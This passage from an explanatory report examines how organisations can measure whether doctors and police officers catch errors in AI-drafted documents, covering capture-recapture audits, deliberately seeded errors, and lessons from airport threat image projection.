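The method depends on the auditors working independently. If they compare notes, they will find more of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, with one concentrating on doses and the other on missing symptoms, they will find fewer of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. If one auditor finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with only five in common, the formula gives an estimate of 240, and if they have none in common, it gives no estimate.

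False alarms also distort the estimate. If six of the first auditor's 40 errors were false alarms that the second auditor did not flag, the true counts are 34 and 30 with 24 in common, and the estimated total falls from 50 to about 43. After both auditors have finished their lists, and before anyone applies the formula, they have to settle which items are genuine errors and which entries describe the same error in different words.

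A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for any auditor to detect. Suppose the batch also contained 30 omissions that neither auditor could find, because nobody had mentioned the missing facts aloud and the auditors had only the recording. The counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate 50, but the true total would be 80.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others, even if none are impossible to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, and each auditor has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each auditor will typically find 40 easy errors and ten hard ones, and the two will have 32 easy errors and two hard ones in common. The formula then gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors instead of 100.

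In *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) made this objection to a related model of proofreading, which assumed that a reader has the same chance of catching every misprint. In one case that Tierney thought quite plausible, readers caught 90% of misprints on average, but some misprints were harder to catch than others. The true number remaining was 22 times the estimate.

Software engineers have tested the method on documents whose errors they knew. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Six to eight people had separately read each of eight requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two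 or more inspectors, applied several versions of the method to each team's findings, and compared the estimates with the true number of defects.

With two inspectors, three of the versions typically fell short by 36% to 52%, including 45% for the one that shares the assumptions of the simple formula. With three inspectors, the same versions fell short by 28% to 34%. Another version came closer on average with two inspectors but sometimes overshot badly. Briand and colleagues concluded that the estimates are not accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors, and that the best versions allow some defects to be harder to find than others.

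If the estimate from the two auditors in the example were also 45% too low, the true number of errors would be about 91, and they would have missed 45 of them, not four. An organisation can't just add a correction of this size, though. When Briand and colleagues corrected each document's estimate by the typical shortfall on the others, some estimates from two or three inspectors remained far too low and others became far too high.

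Few hospitals or police departments will pay four people to audit every sampled document. Even Zhou and colleagues, with a research budget, had two annotators mark up only 33 of their 651 versions because the work took so long. It is still worth having two auditors check part of the sample. If their lists of errors overlap little, that is a clear sign that a single auditor's count is too low. If the lists overlap heavily, the auditors find the same errors, but both may be missing others.

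Errors that auditors miss are likely to be ones that reviewers missed too. In the worked example, suppose 12 more of the 400 drafts contained an error that neither the reviewers nor the auditors noticed, so the errors remained in the signed documents. The true p would be 15% instead of 12%, and R would be 8% instead of 5%. The reviewers would have corrected 28 of 60 flawed drafts, so d would be 47%, not the 58% that the audit reported.

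## Seeding known errors to measure what reviewers catch

An organisation that plants errors in its own drafts knows where they are without an audit. Suppose a hospital changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in one draft and the doctor signs it without an edit. The hospital knows the draft was wrong, so accuracy cannot explain the missing edit. The doctor either missed the error or saw it and left it in, and few doctors would knowingly sign a tenfold overdose.

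An organisation can measure the correction rate (d) by seeding enough drafts with known errors and counting how many of them reviewers fix. This avoids relying on auditors, who tend to miss the same errors as the reviewers. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests something similar. Its guidance for organisations whose staff check AI decisions, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that the human check is meaningful.

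### Mills's estimate

The method comes from software testing. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM suggested planting known errors in a program to estimate how many others it contained. He made the suggestion in internal memos, according to Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force.

Suppose somebody seeds 50 errors in a program, and testers find 30 of them, or 60%, along with 45 natural errors that nobody planted. If they also found 60% of the natural errors, the program started with 45 / 0.6 = 75 of them, and 30 remain. In general, if testers find s of S seeded errors and n natural ones, the estimated total number of natural errors is nS/s.

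The same arithmetic works for signed documents. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 seeded drafts, d is 60%. If they also correct natural errors in 45 of 500 other drafts, then about 75 of the 500 had an error (p is 15%) and about 30 still had it when signed (R is 6%).

This is the capture-recapture formula with a list of planted errors in place of one auditor's list. Polytechnic Institute of New York noted that the two methods are statistically identical if every error is equally easy to find.

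The estimate is imprecise. With 30 of 50 seeded errors found, the 95% interval for the share found runs from about 46% to 72%, which implies 62 to 97 natural errors in total and 17 to 52 remaining. With fewer seeded errors, finding one more or one fewer can change the estimate a lot. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 natural errors and 20 seeded ones, and a tester finds 25 errors in all. If five of those are seeded, the estimate is the correct 80. If six are, it drops to 63, and if four are, it rises to 105.

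A larger sample fixes that problem, but the formula still assumes that seeded and natural errors are equally easy to find. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, makes the estimate conditional on the seeded faults being representative of the actual ones. If the testers caught 60% of the seeded errors but only 30% of the natural ones, the 45 natural errors they found came from a total of 150, so 105 remain, not 30. Reviewers look better than they are when the seeded errors are too easy to find, and worse when they are too hard.

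### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), led by Biro, is the best-known study to plant errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in a Baltimore-Washington area hospital system took part. Each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictional patients, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them.

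Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for stomach flu.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that physicians sent 35 to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average.

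Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, but only 7 to 9 sent the draft unedited. So between 4 (13 − 9) and 8 (15 − 7) physicians edited each draft and still sent the error.

| What physicians did with each flawed draft | Physicians (of 20) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 | 25–35% |
| Edited the draft but left the error | 4 to 8 | 20–40% |
| Sent the draft unedited | 7 to 9 | 35–45% |

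So an edit doesn't prove that a physician checked the draft. The physicians edited 55 to 65% of the flawed drafts but corrected only 25 to 35%. A manager who counted every edit as a catch would have credited them with roughly twice as many catches as they made. Some of the physicians in the middle row may have sensed a problem, because the researchers tested whether the reply dealt with the error sufficiently. A doctor who told the child's parents to call back if things got worse might have been uneasy about the draft and still have missed the ketoacidosis.

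The physicians' opinions of the drafts were also a poor guide to how well they had reviewed them. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

The 25 to 35% correction rate is specific to these four errors and these 20 people, so it isn't a general value of d. Other errors might have given a very different rate. Doctors answering real patients may take more care than doctors in a simulation, or less if they have 40 messages waiting.

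### Which errors to plant

Axon's Draft One can also plant errors, though very crude ones. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, confirms that a department can set the program to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene, to ensure that officers read and edit the draft. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies were saying they wouldn't use the option. Kelley (2025), in *AI Witness*, an article in the Denver weekly Westword, reports that in Colorado the Frederick and Wheat Ridge departments use it, while Arvada and Westminster have disabled it.

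An officer who leaves a planted error, such as a flying squirrel, in a report has almost certainly not read that part of it. But an officer can delete the squirrel after a quick skim, without checking any facts against the recording. If officers caught every planted error, their department would know that they look at their drafts, but it would know very little about how many wrong names or times they sign off on.

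Seeded errors are more informative when they copy mistakes the program makes. An officer in Arvada demonstrated Draft One for Kelley with an intern posing as the victim of a car theft. The intern spelled out her surname as Martines, but the draft had "Martinez", and it called the vape pen she had left in the car a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors, but a reporter was present and the conversation was only minutes old. A swapped letter in a name would make a good seeded error, because an officer can find it only by remembering the conversation or checking the transcript.

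An organisation can use its own audit to choose which errors to seed and in what proportions, since proportions from other audits may not fit. Omissions make up 54 to 86% of the errors in the published audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but only 23.1% of the errors in their own. The mix matters because some errors are much easier to notice than others. *ReXErr* (2024), which describes a method for generating realistic errors, reports that readers can fairly easily spot when an AI radiology report refers to an earlier scan that doesn't exist, but often miss false findings and omissions.

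A reasonable remedy is to seed several types of error and estimate the number of each type separately. Suppose 30 of the 50 seeded errors are wrong details and 20 are omissions, and reviewers catch 24 of the details (80%) and six of the omissions (30%). The overall catch rate is still 30 out of 50. If the 45 natural errors that reviewers found were 24 wrong details and 21 omissions, the drafts contained about 24 / 0.8 = 30 wrong details and 21 / 0.3 = 70 omissions, or 100 natural errors in all. Reviewers therefore missed about 55 errors, while the pooled estimate of 75 implied that they missed 30.

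Seeded errors also have to be significant enough to need correcting. *RadMatch* (2026), a study of automated ways to grade radiology reports, planted errors that were intended to be clinically significant. Four board-certified radiologists then marked the errors without knowing what had been planted. They graded 71% of the invented findings insignificant, since an added finding is often benign. If a reviewer leaves an error like that alone, the organisation might mistake a sensible judgement for a lapse of attention.

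It is therefore worth having other professionals vet the errors first. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee radiologist inserted the errors, and board-certified radiologists reread the reports and kept or removed each error by consensus, leaving 397 errors in 100 reports. A median of four per report is fine for testing software, but reviewers who encountered four errors in every draft would soon stop trusting the drafts.

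The difficulty of judging which errors are significant affects a small trial whose drafts were much closer to real work. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three radiology-trained readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and put one to three errors into half of them. An independent radiologist then checked every signed report for clinically significant errors. The 30 reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, and the 29 that began from the template averaged 0.38. The difference was not statistically significant.

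Those averages amount to about eight errors against eleven. If about half of the 30 drafts had at least one planted error, they started with 15 or more, so the readers may have removed many of them, or the checker may have considered some too minor to count. Acosta and colleagues would have needed to follow each planted error from draft to signed report to tell which. The reporting screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong. That drew the readers' eyes to planted false findings but didn't help them notice findings that GPT-4 had left out.

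### Drafts with nothing wrong in them

A reviewer who suspects that drafts contain planted errors may start to "correct" text that was right. An organisation can count these false corrections only if it also tracks reviewers' edits to drafts or passages it knows to be correct.

Translators who correct machine translations have the same problem. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared how translators and experts in language technology handled these translations.

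| What the editor did | Technology experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Put a wrong passage right | 255 | 194 |
| Edited a wrong passage but left it wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left a wrong passage alone | 68 | 131 |
| Made a correct passage wrong | 33 | 26 |

The technology experts fixed 72% of the wrong passages and the translators 54%. The experts also introduced errors into slightly more passages that had been correct, though that difference was not statistically significant. These new errors made up a quarter of the errors in their finished texts (33 of 131). The experts' texts still had fewer errors than the translators', which had 190, but counting only the errors each group caught would have overstated the experts' lead.

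Reviewers don't always make false corrections. In *RadMatch*, the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the 16 reports without a planted error, and they considered none of the three significant. However, they were marking errors rather than rewriting the text.

Clean drafts can also help estimate how often reviewers remove seeded errors by accident. A doctor who shortens every note will delete some errors without noticing them. To measure this, a hospital could give some reviewers a sentence with the wrong dose and others the same sentence with the right one. Suppose reviewers remove the sentence or change the dose in 60% of the seeded copies and 10% of the clean ones. If x is the share who noticed the error, and the rest still change the sentence 10% of the time, then x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.6, and x is about 56%. That figure is the better measure of whether doctors are checking.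 A hospital that cares only about what reaches the patient can use the 60%, because deleting an error by accident still removes it.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a 2026 trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the course had not fully protected them. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the gap to the planted errors.

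### How many errors to plant

Researchers tend to plant errors far more often than reviewers normally see them. Errors appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts and half of Acosta's, whereas Davis physicians reported a serious error in 5.3% of theirs. If reviewers check more carefully after finding an error, a high seeding rate will make them look more careful than they usually are.

The order of the drafts may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.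 The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the product was simulated. But real reviewers also start with a run of good drafts, which a study that begins with a seeded error will not reproduce.

A large organisation can seed errors at a low rate and still measure d fairly quickly. A health system that signs 10,000 notes a month could seed 1% of them and have 100 results by the end of the month. If doctors caught 60, the 95% interval for d would run from about 50% to 69%. At the same rate, one doctor who signs 200 notes a month would get only two seeded drafts. If that doctor caught 14 of 24 over a year, the interval would run from about 39% to 76%, which is a weak basis for disciplining anyone.

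In *Estimating the Number of Faults*, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) found that seeding a few faults in software greatly improves the estimate of how many real faults it contains when testers have found few of them. Once testers have found about two-thirds of the real faults, seeding has almost no net benefit, because the extra precision barely justifies the effort of detecting the seeded faults.

The two-thirds threshold probably doesn't apply to signed documents. Software testers keep searching the same program, so they can also learn from how quickly they stop finding new faults. A doctor usually reads a draft once, which gives no such trend. Lloyd and colleagues explain that, without separate information, the number of faults and the chance of finding each one are largely confounded in the data. This is the same difficulty as separating p from d.

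### Simulation or live work

Seeding errors in a simulation is safer because no patient can receive them. Every reviewer can also get the same drafts, and experts can vet each error beforehand. The tutorial *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing AI message tools in an isolated environment because early work in live patient records can threaten data integrity and patient safety.

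Simulation suits some documents better than others. A physician can judge a reply to an invented patient from the patient's message and perhaps an invented record. But doctors normally check a visit note against their memory of the visit, which reviewers of an invented note don't have. The organisers could have doctors interview actors and then review drafts of notes on those conversations, but this costs much more. Police officers could likewise review draft reports of staged encounters.

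People in a simulation also know somebody is watching. Live seeding avoids this, but somebody has to alter real drafts quickly, with little time to vet the changes. An alteration may turn out not to be an error, for example if a deleted fact still appears elsewhere in the note.

A hospital can put messages from fictitious patients, with flawed AI drafts attached, into the doctors' ordinary inbox. The doctors then review the drafts under normal time pressure, and no real patient receives the replies. Some doctors would presumably notice that they had never met the patient, but this matters less in a shared inbox than in a small practice.

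### What to tell the staff

Reviewers should not know which drafts contain seeded errors, or how many. It is harder to decide whether they should know that the programme exists. Keeping it secret gives a more natural measurement, but can make staff lose trust in the organisation, as Berdahl and colleagues found when three doctors withdrew their data.

Telling reviewers that errors are being seeded will probably make them check more carefully, which some advocates have wanted. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors to train and motivate programmers. He borrowed the idea from an American air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep operators alert, much as airports now insert images of weapons into baggage scans. He thought programmers would be less overconfident if they knew that somebody else had put errors in the program.

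People do better when finding errors is the whole job. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. Biro's physicians caught 25 to 35%. Much of that gap must come from differences in the errors, since the radiology set included spelling mistakes and left-right confusions, but the instructions probably explain some of it.

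A value of d from an announced programme describes reviewers who expect planted errors, and it is the right value while the programme continues. If the hospital seeds drafts for three months, announces a good result and stops, it shouldn't assume that its doctors will keep checking as carefully.

### Keeping seeded errors out of the record

Cameron passes on a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that inserting faults "involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". In his worked example, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 natural ones. He estimates that 108 faults remain in the program, including 27 seeded ones.

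A live programme therefore needs a block, a step that removes any surviving seeded error after the reviewer signs and before the document goes anywhere. The software would save what the reviewer signed, restore the correct text and tell the reviewer what happened. The warning has to come after the signature, because an earlier one would prompt the correction that the organisation is trying to measure.

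Searching for the exact planted words can miss an error that is still in the document, because a reviewer can easily reword a sentence and keep the wrong dose. For each flawed draft in Biro's simulation, four to eight physicians edited the text and left the error in. A person should check every seeded document before its release, which is manageable at 100 a month. If the planted error was an omission, that person has to put the missing fact back.

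A block at the signature also cannot stop a reviewer from acting on a seeded error before signing. A doctor who reads a seeded dose in the draft may order it before finishing the note. In live work, it is safer to plant only errors that could do little harm if they escaped, such as a wrong date for a previous visit, and to keep dangerous ones for simulations. But reviewers may knowingly leave a trivial error alone, so the live catch rate will be a weaker measure of how well they catch serious errors.

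Police reports are harder to protect. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and transfer it to the records system, a police spokesman told Kelley. The block would have to be in the records system, because one inside Draft One would act before most of the editing. Blocks can also fail, as Draft One's safeguards against unread reports have.

Planted errors may also stay on file after the test. According to EFF's description of the bill that became California's SB 524, police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer could then find a planted false statement in the draft and take it for the program's own mistake. Before seeding errors in real cases, a department should ask its prosecutors whether they would accept the practice. It would also need a dated log of every sentence it planted.

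## Whether catching seeded errors predicts catching real ones

Seeding measures how often reviewers fix planted errors, but an organisation wants to know how often they fix real ones, and the two rates may differ. Researchers have been able to compare detection of planted and real items in airport security, because airports add false weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and also send testers through checkpoints with real prohibited items.

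Threat image projection shows airport screeners false weapons in X-rays of real bags. A computer adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position in the X-rays of a small share of bags, usually 1 to 4%. Fobes and McAnulty (1995) planned its evaluation for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System*, and many airports now use the technique.

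If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projection. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. If the screener clears a bag with a projected threat, the system records a miss and displays a message.

A screener's hit rate is the share of projected threats they detect, which corresponds to the share of seeded errors that a doctor fixes. Under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must take extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores.

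### How many images a dependable score takes

A score is reliable if the screener would get a similar score with different images. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, in this case how well the screener finds real threats. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested both properties on four years of records from a European airport. The system there was meant to project threats onto 2.9% of cabin bags, and the records covered 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners.

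To measure reliability, they randomly split each screener's results in half, calculated a hit rate for each half, and checked how closely the two rates agreed across screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance, such as who got the hard images.

Reliability rises with the number of images. If a score has reliability r, a score from k times as many images has a reliability of

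kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, for example, doubling the number of images raises a reliability of 0.7 to 0.82. The formula closely matched the airport's data.

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Images per screener (average) | Range over eight half-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about one person | 214 | 159 to 324 |
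| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about one person | 481 | 357 to 728 |

In the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Hit rates then rose until many screeners scored too near the top of the scale to be told apart, and by the last half-year the same reliability required 189 images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so most of the library stayed the same.

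Easy images had caused the same trouble in an earlier study. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that the reliability of cabin-bag screeners' scores never exceeded 0.58, even with seven months of data. Nearly all of these screeners had very high hit rates. Checked-baggage screeners saw harder images, and their scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after one month and more than 0.9 after six.

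### Scores on false threats and results with real ones

Buser and colleagues tested the validity of hit rates by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across nearly 1,200 covert tests, about 470 screeners found the item 79% of the time on average.

Screeners with higher hit rates on projected threats did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation (roughly, the typical gap between a screener and the average) higher a screener's hit rate was. Starting from the 79% average in the covert tests, a screener whose hit rate was one standard deviation above the average hit rate would find about 85% of the hidden items, and a screener one below would find about 72%.

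The association is real but modest, and it was measured with an average of 1,072 images per screener. A score based on only 100 images would vary more by chance and should predict covert tests somewhat less well.

The difficulty of the test mattered more than a difference of that size between screeners. The odds of finding the item in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. The airport's staff reviewed the difficulty ratings after they knew the outcome, which may have exaggerated the gap. Still, a hospital's choice of seeded errors will probably affect the catch rate a great deal.

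Earlier evidence was mixed. *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) mainly tested whether a tablet game could predict how well American screeners do their jobs. According to Buser and colleagues, it also compared projected-threat scores with covert test results, and found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. At 0.31, one score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The newer study is larger and deserves more weight, but it covers only one airport.

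Even there, the hit rate was a poor guide to the share of real threats that screeners catch. Screeners did better on projected threats than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a score of 90% to find 90% of actual threats. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners with each other or over time.

### False threats that look false

One possible reason for the gap is that some projected threats look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. At least one of these problems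 appeared in 34% of the images. The problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

If screeners had learned to look for the flaws, their scores would show how well they spot bad image editing. The same three researchers tested whether the flaws helped in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by showing the images to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the odd angles the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Only about one image in six had an odd angle, yet screeners at the airport detected 88% of projected threats, so they must have found most of the threats in some other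 way.

The simplicity of the bags made a larger difference. When the researchers excluded images of bags with little in them, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, while the system often put its threats in nearly empty trays.

An organisation could make the same mistake by seeding errors in short, simple notes. Natural errors may well be more common in long notes about complicated patients, where the program has more to get wrong and errors are harder to spot in the longer text.

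### How seeding changes the attention it measures

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. This prevalence effect also appeared when students sorted images of blood cells. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment with simulated baggage in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport scanning and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

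This is partly because searchers become more willing to say that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms, decide more quickly that there is nothing to find, and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image.

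Some of these misses are just hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many disappeared when people could correct their answers. Chen and Howe note that this works for easy searches but not for difficult ones. An "Are you sure?" button might therefore help a doctor who clicked "sign" too soon, but would probably do little for one who read the note and missed an omission.

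Airports insert images of threats into X-ray scans partly to counteract the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport security officers examined five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe cite other experiments in which the benefit wore off within a few dozen images.

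Seeding makes reviewers more alert, which is good for safety but complicates measurement, because a catch rate measured during seeding may not hold after it stops. This matters less at airports, because they project threats permanently. If a hospital stopped seeding and the alertness faded as quickly as in those experiments, a doctor with 20 drafts a day would lose it in two or three days.

The effect is probably weaker for AI drafts than for bags, at least while the drafts are poor. Guns and bombs are so rare in real luggage that nearly every one a screener sees is a projection, whereas drafts already contain errors. If 12% of drafts have a natural error and a hospital seeds errors in another 3%, the total rises only to about 15%. If a better program cuts natural errors to 0.5%, the same seeding raises the total to about 3.5%, seven times the natural rate.

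The type of seeded error also matters. Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles didn't help them find a rare gun. By analogy, a hospital that seeds only wrong doses may make its doctors better at checking doses but no better at noticing missing symptoms.

### Why a hit rate needs a false-alarm rate

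A screener can get a high hit rate by calling most bags suspicious. Hofer and Schwaninger (2004), in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, suggest that many screeners moved in this direction the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This added caution raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags called dangerous, without making the screener better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones.

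Suppose one screener detects 80% of threats with a false-alarm rate of 4%, and another detects 90% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The second screener looks better by hit rate. Psychologists combine the two rates in several ways. One is a measure called A′, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

The score is 0.5 for somebody who is guessing and 1 for somebody who never makes a mistake. The screener with the 80% hit rate scores 0.94 and the one with the 90% hit rate scores 0.91, so the one with the lower hit rate ranks higher.

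Chen and Howe's experiments show how easily caution can be mistaken for skill. Volunteers searched noisy images for a letter T, standing in for a tumour, which appeared in 4% of them. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image and a reviewer looked at the images marked positive. The researchers used the time this saved to add many extra images that all contained a T, which raised the share of images with a T to 44%. The volunteers knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

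The arrangement with extra images probably produced more hits and more false alarms, and there was only weak evidence that it made people better at telling targets from non-targets. A second experiment used fuzzy ovals, which look more like real tumours, and also raised both hits and false alarms without a convincing gain in skill. Chen and Howe decided they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

Airports often can't calculate a proper false-alarm rate for cabin bags. The system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected without a seeded threat, and many of those really did break a rule, such as the limit on liquids. The rate of such rejections ranged from 0% to 19% among the cabin-bag screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's 2005 study. For checked baggage, where screeners don't see the passenger, the system can show complete stored images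 of harmless bags, so a proper false-alarm rate can be calculated. For AI drafts, reviewers' false alarms can be measured by counting false corrections to clean passages.

### From bags to drafts

Applying these findings from baggage screening to documents is an inference. A screener looks for a visible object for a few seconds, while a doctor compares a text with a memory, a transcript or a record. The inference is weakest for omissions, such as a symptom left out of the draft, because threat images test only whether screeners notice something that is there.

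The most useful lesson for a hospital is probably how many seeded errors it needs. A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day, 3% of them seeded, sees 0.6 seeded errors a day. Reaching 100 takes about 167 working days, or roughly eight months. At the airport's averages, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 357 working days, and 0.9 would take 802, more than three years. The hospital might well replace the drafting program in that time. Seeding 10% of drafts would cut the 167 days to 50, but somebody would have to vet and remove more than three times as many errors each day, and doctors would be working with much worse drafts than usual.

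The number of seeds needed also depends on how much doctors differ, which we can't learn from airport data. Suppose doctors catch 60% of seeded errors on average. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, reaching a reliability of 0.7 takes about 23 seeds per doctor, or 38 working days. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, it takes about 220 seeds, or a year and a half. A hospital can run a pilot to see which case is closer to the truth, but it shouldn't assume the larger spread.

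Even a reliable catch rate for seeded errors doesn't predict how well reviewers catch real ones if they can recognise the seeds. If every seeded error is a changed number, doctors who receive feedback will soon notice, and some will check the numbers and skim the rest. Their catch rate would rise while they missed more real errors. Reusing the same errors has a similar effect, so a rising catch rate is better evidence of improvement if it also rises for types of error the doctors haven't seen before.

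Feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when they learn that a suspicious object wasn't a projection, according to Buser and colleagues. Similarly, a doctor who finds a planted error may assume it was the draft's only mistake and stop looking. Having screeners examine the bag again after a projection is a sensible precaution, and a drafting program could likewise ask doctors to recheck the corrected note.

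A hospital could check whether its seeded errors are valid with an independent error audit, which would serve the same purpose as the covert tests. If the seeds are valid, doctors who catch more of them should also leave fewer natural errors in their signed notes. Biro's simulation could not show this, since its doctors never reviewed drafts for their real patients. The audit would be expensive. Matching the airport's 1,184 covert tests would require 1,184 drafts with natural errors, and if 12% of drafts have one, auditors would have to compare nearly 10,000 drafts with their signed notes. A large health system might manage that over several years.

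Group results are much more practical to collect. Fifty doctors who each see 0.6 seeds a day produce 100 results in four working days. Because the airport scores followed real detection only loosely, the hospital should treat the group's catch rate as a rough guide to how many natural errors its doctors correct, and probably one that is too high. The rate is more reliable for showing change, such as after training or a rise in workload, if the seeds stay equally hard.

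Seeding can also compare drafting tools, or two ways of presenting the same draft. For example, a hospital could test whether doctors catch more errors when the program links each statement to its source. The 50 doctors would use the versions with and without links in random order, with the same types of error seeded in each. In about 27 working days they would review 400 seeds with each version, which is usually enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%. If the seeds were unrealistic, that would affect both versions, so it would distort the comparison less than either catch rate. The comparison would show which version helps doctors catch more planted errors, but not which tool makes fewer errors of its own.

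Ranking individual doctors on a few seeded errors is much harder to defend. Even at the airport, 82% of screeners saw too few projected threats in the last half-year for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Suppose 20 doctors all catch 60% of errors in the long run, and a hospital tests each on ten seeded errors. By chance alone, the best doctor would typically catch nine and the worst three.

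## Reading the edit rate once the audit and the seeded errors are in

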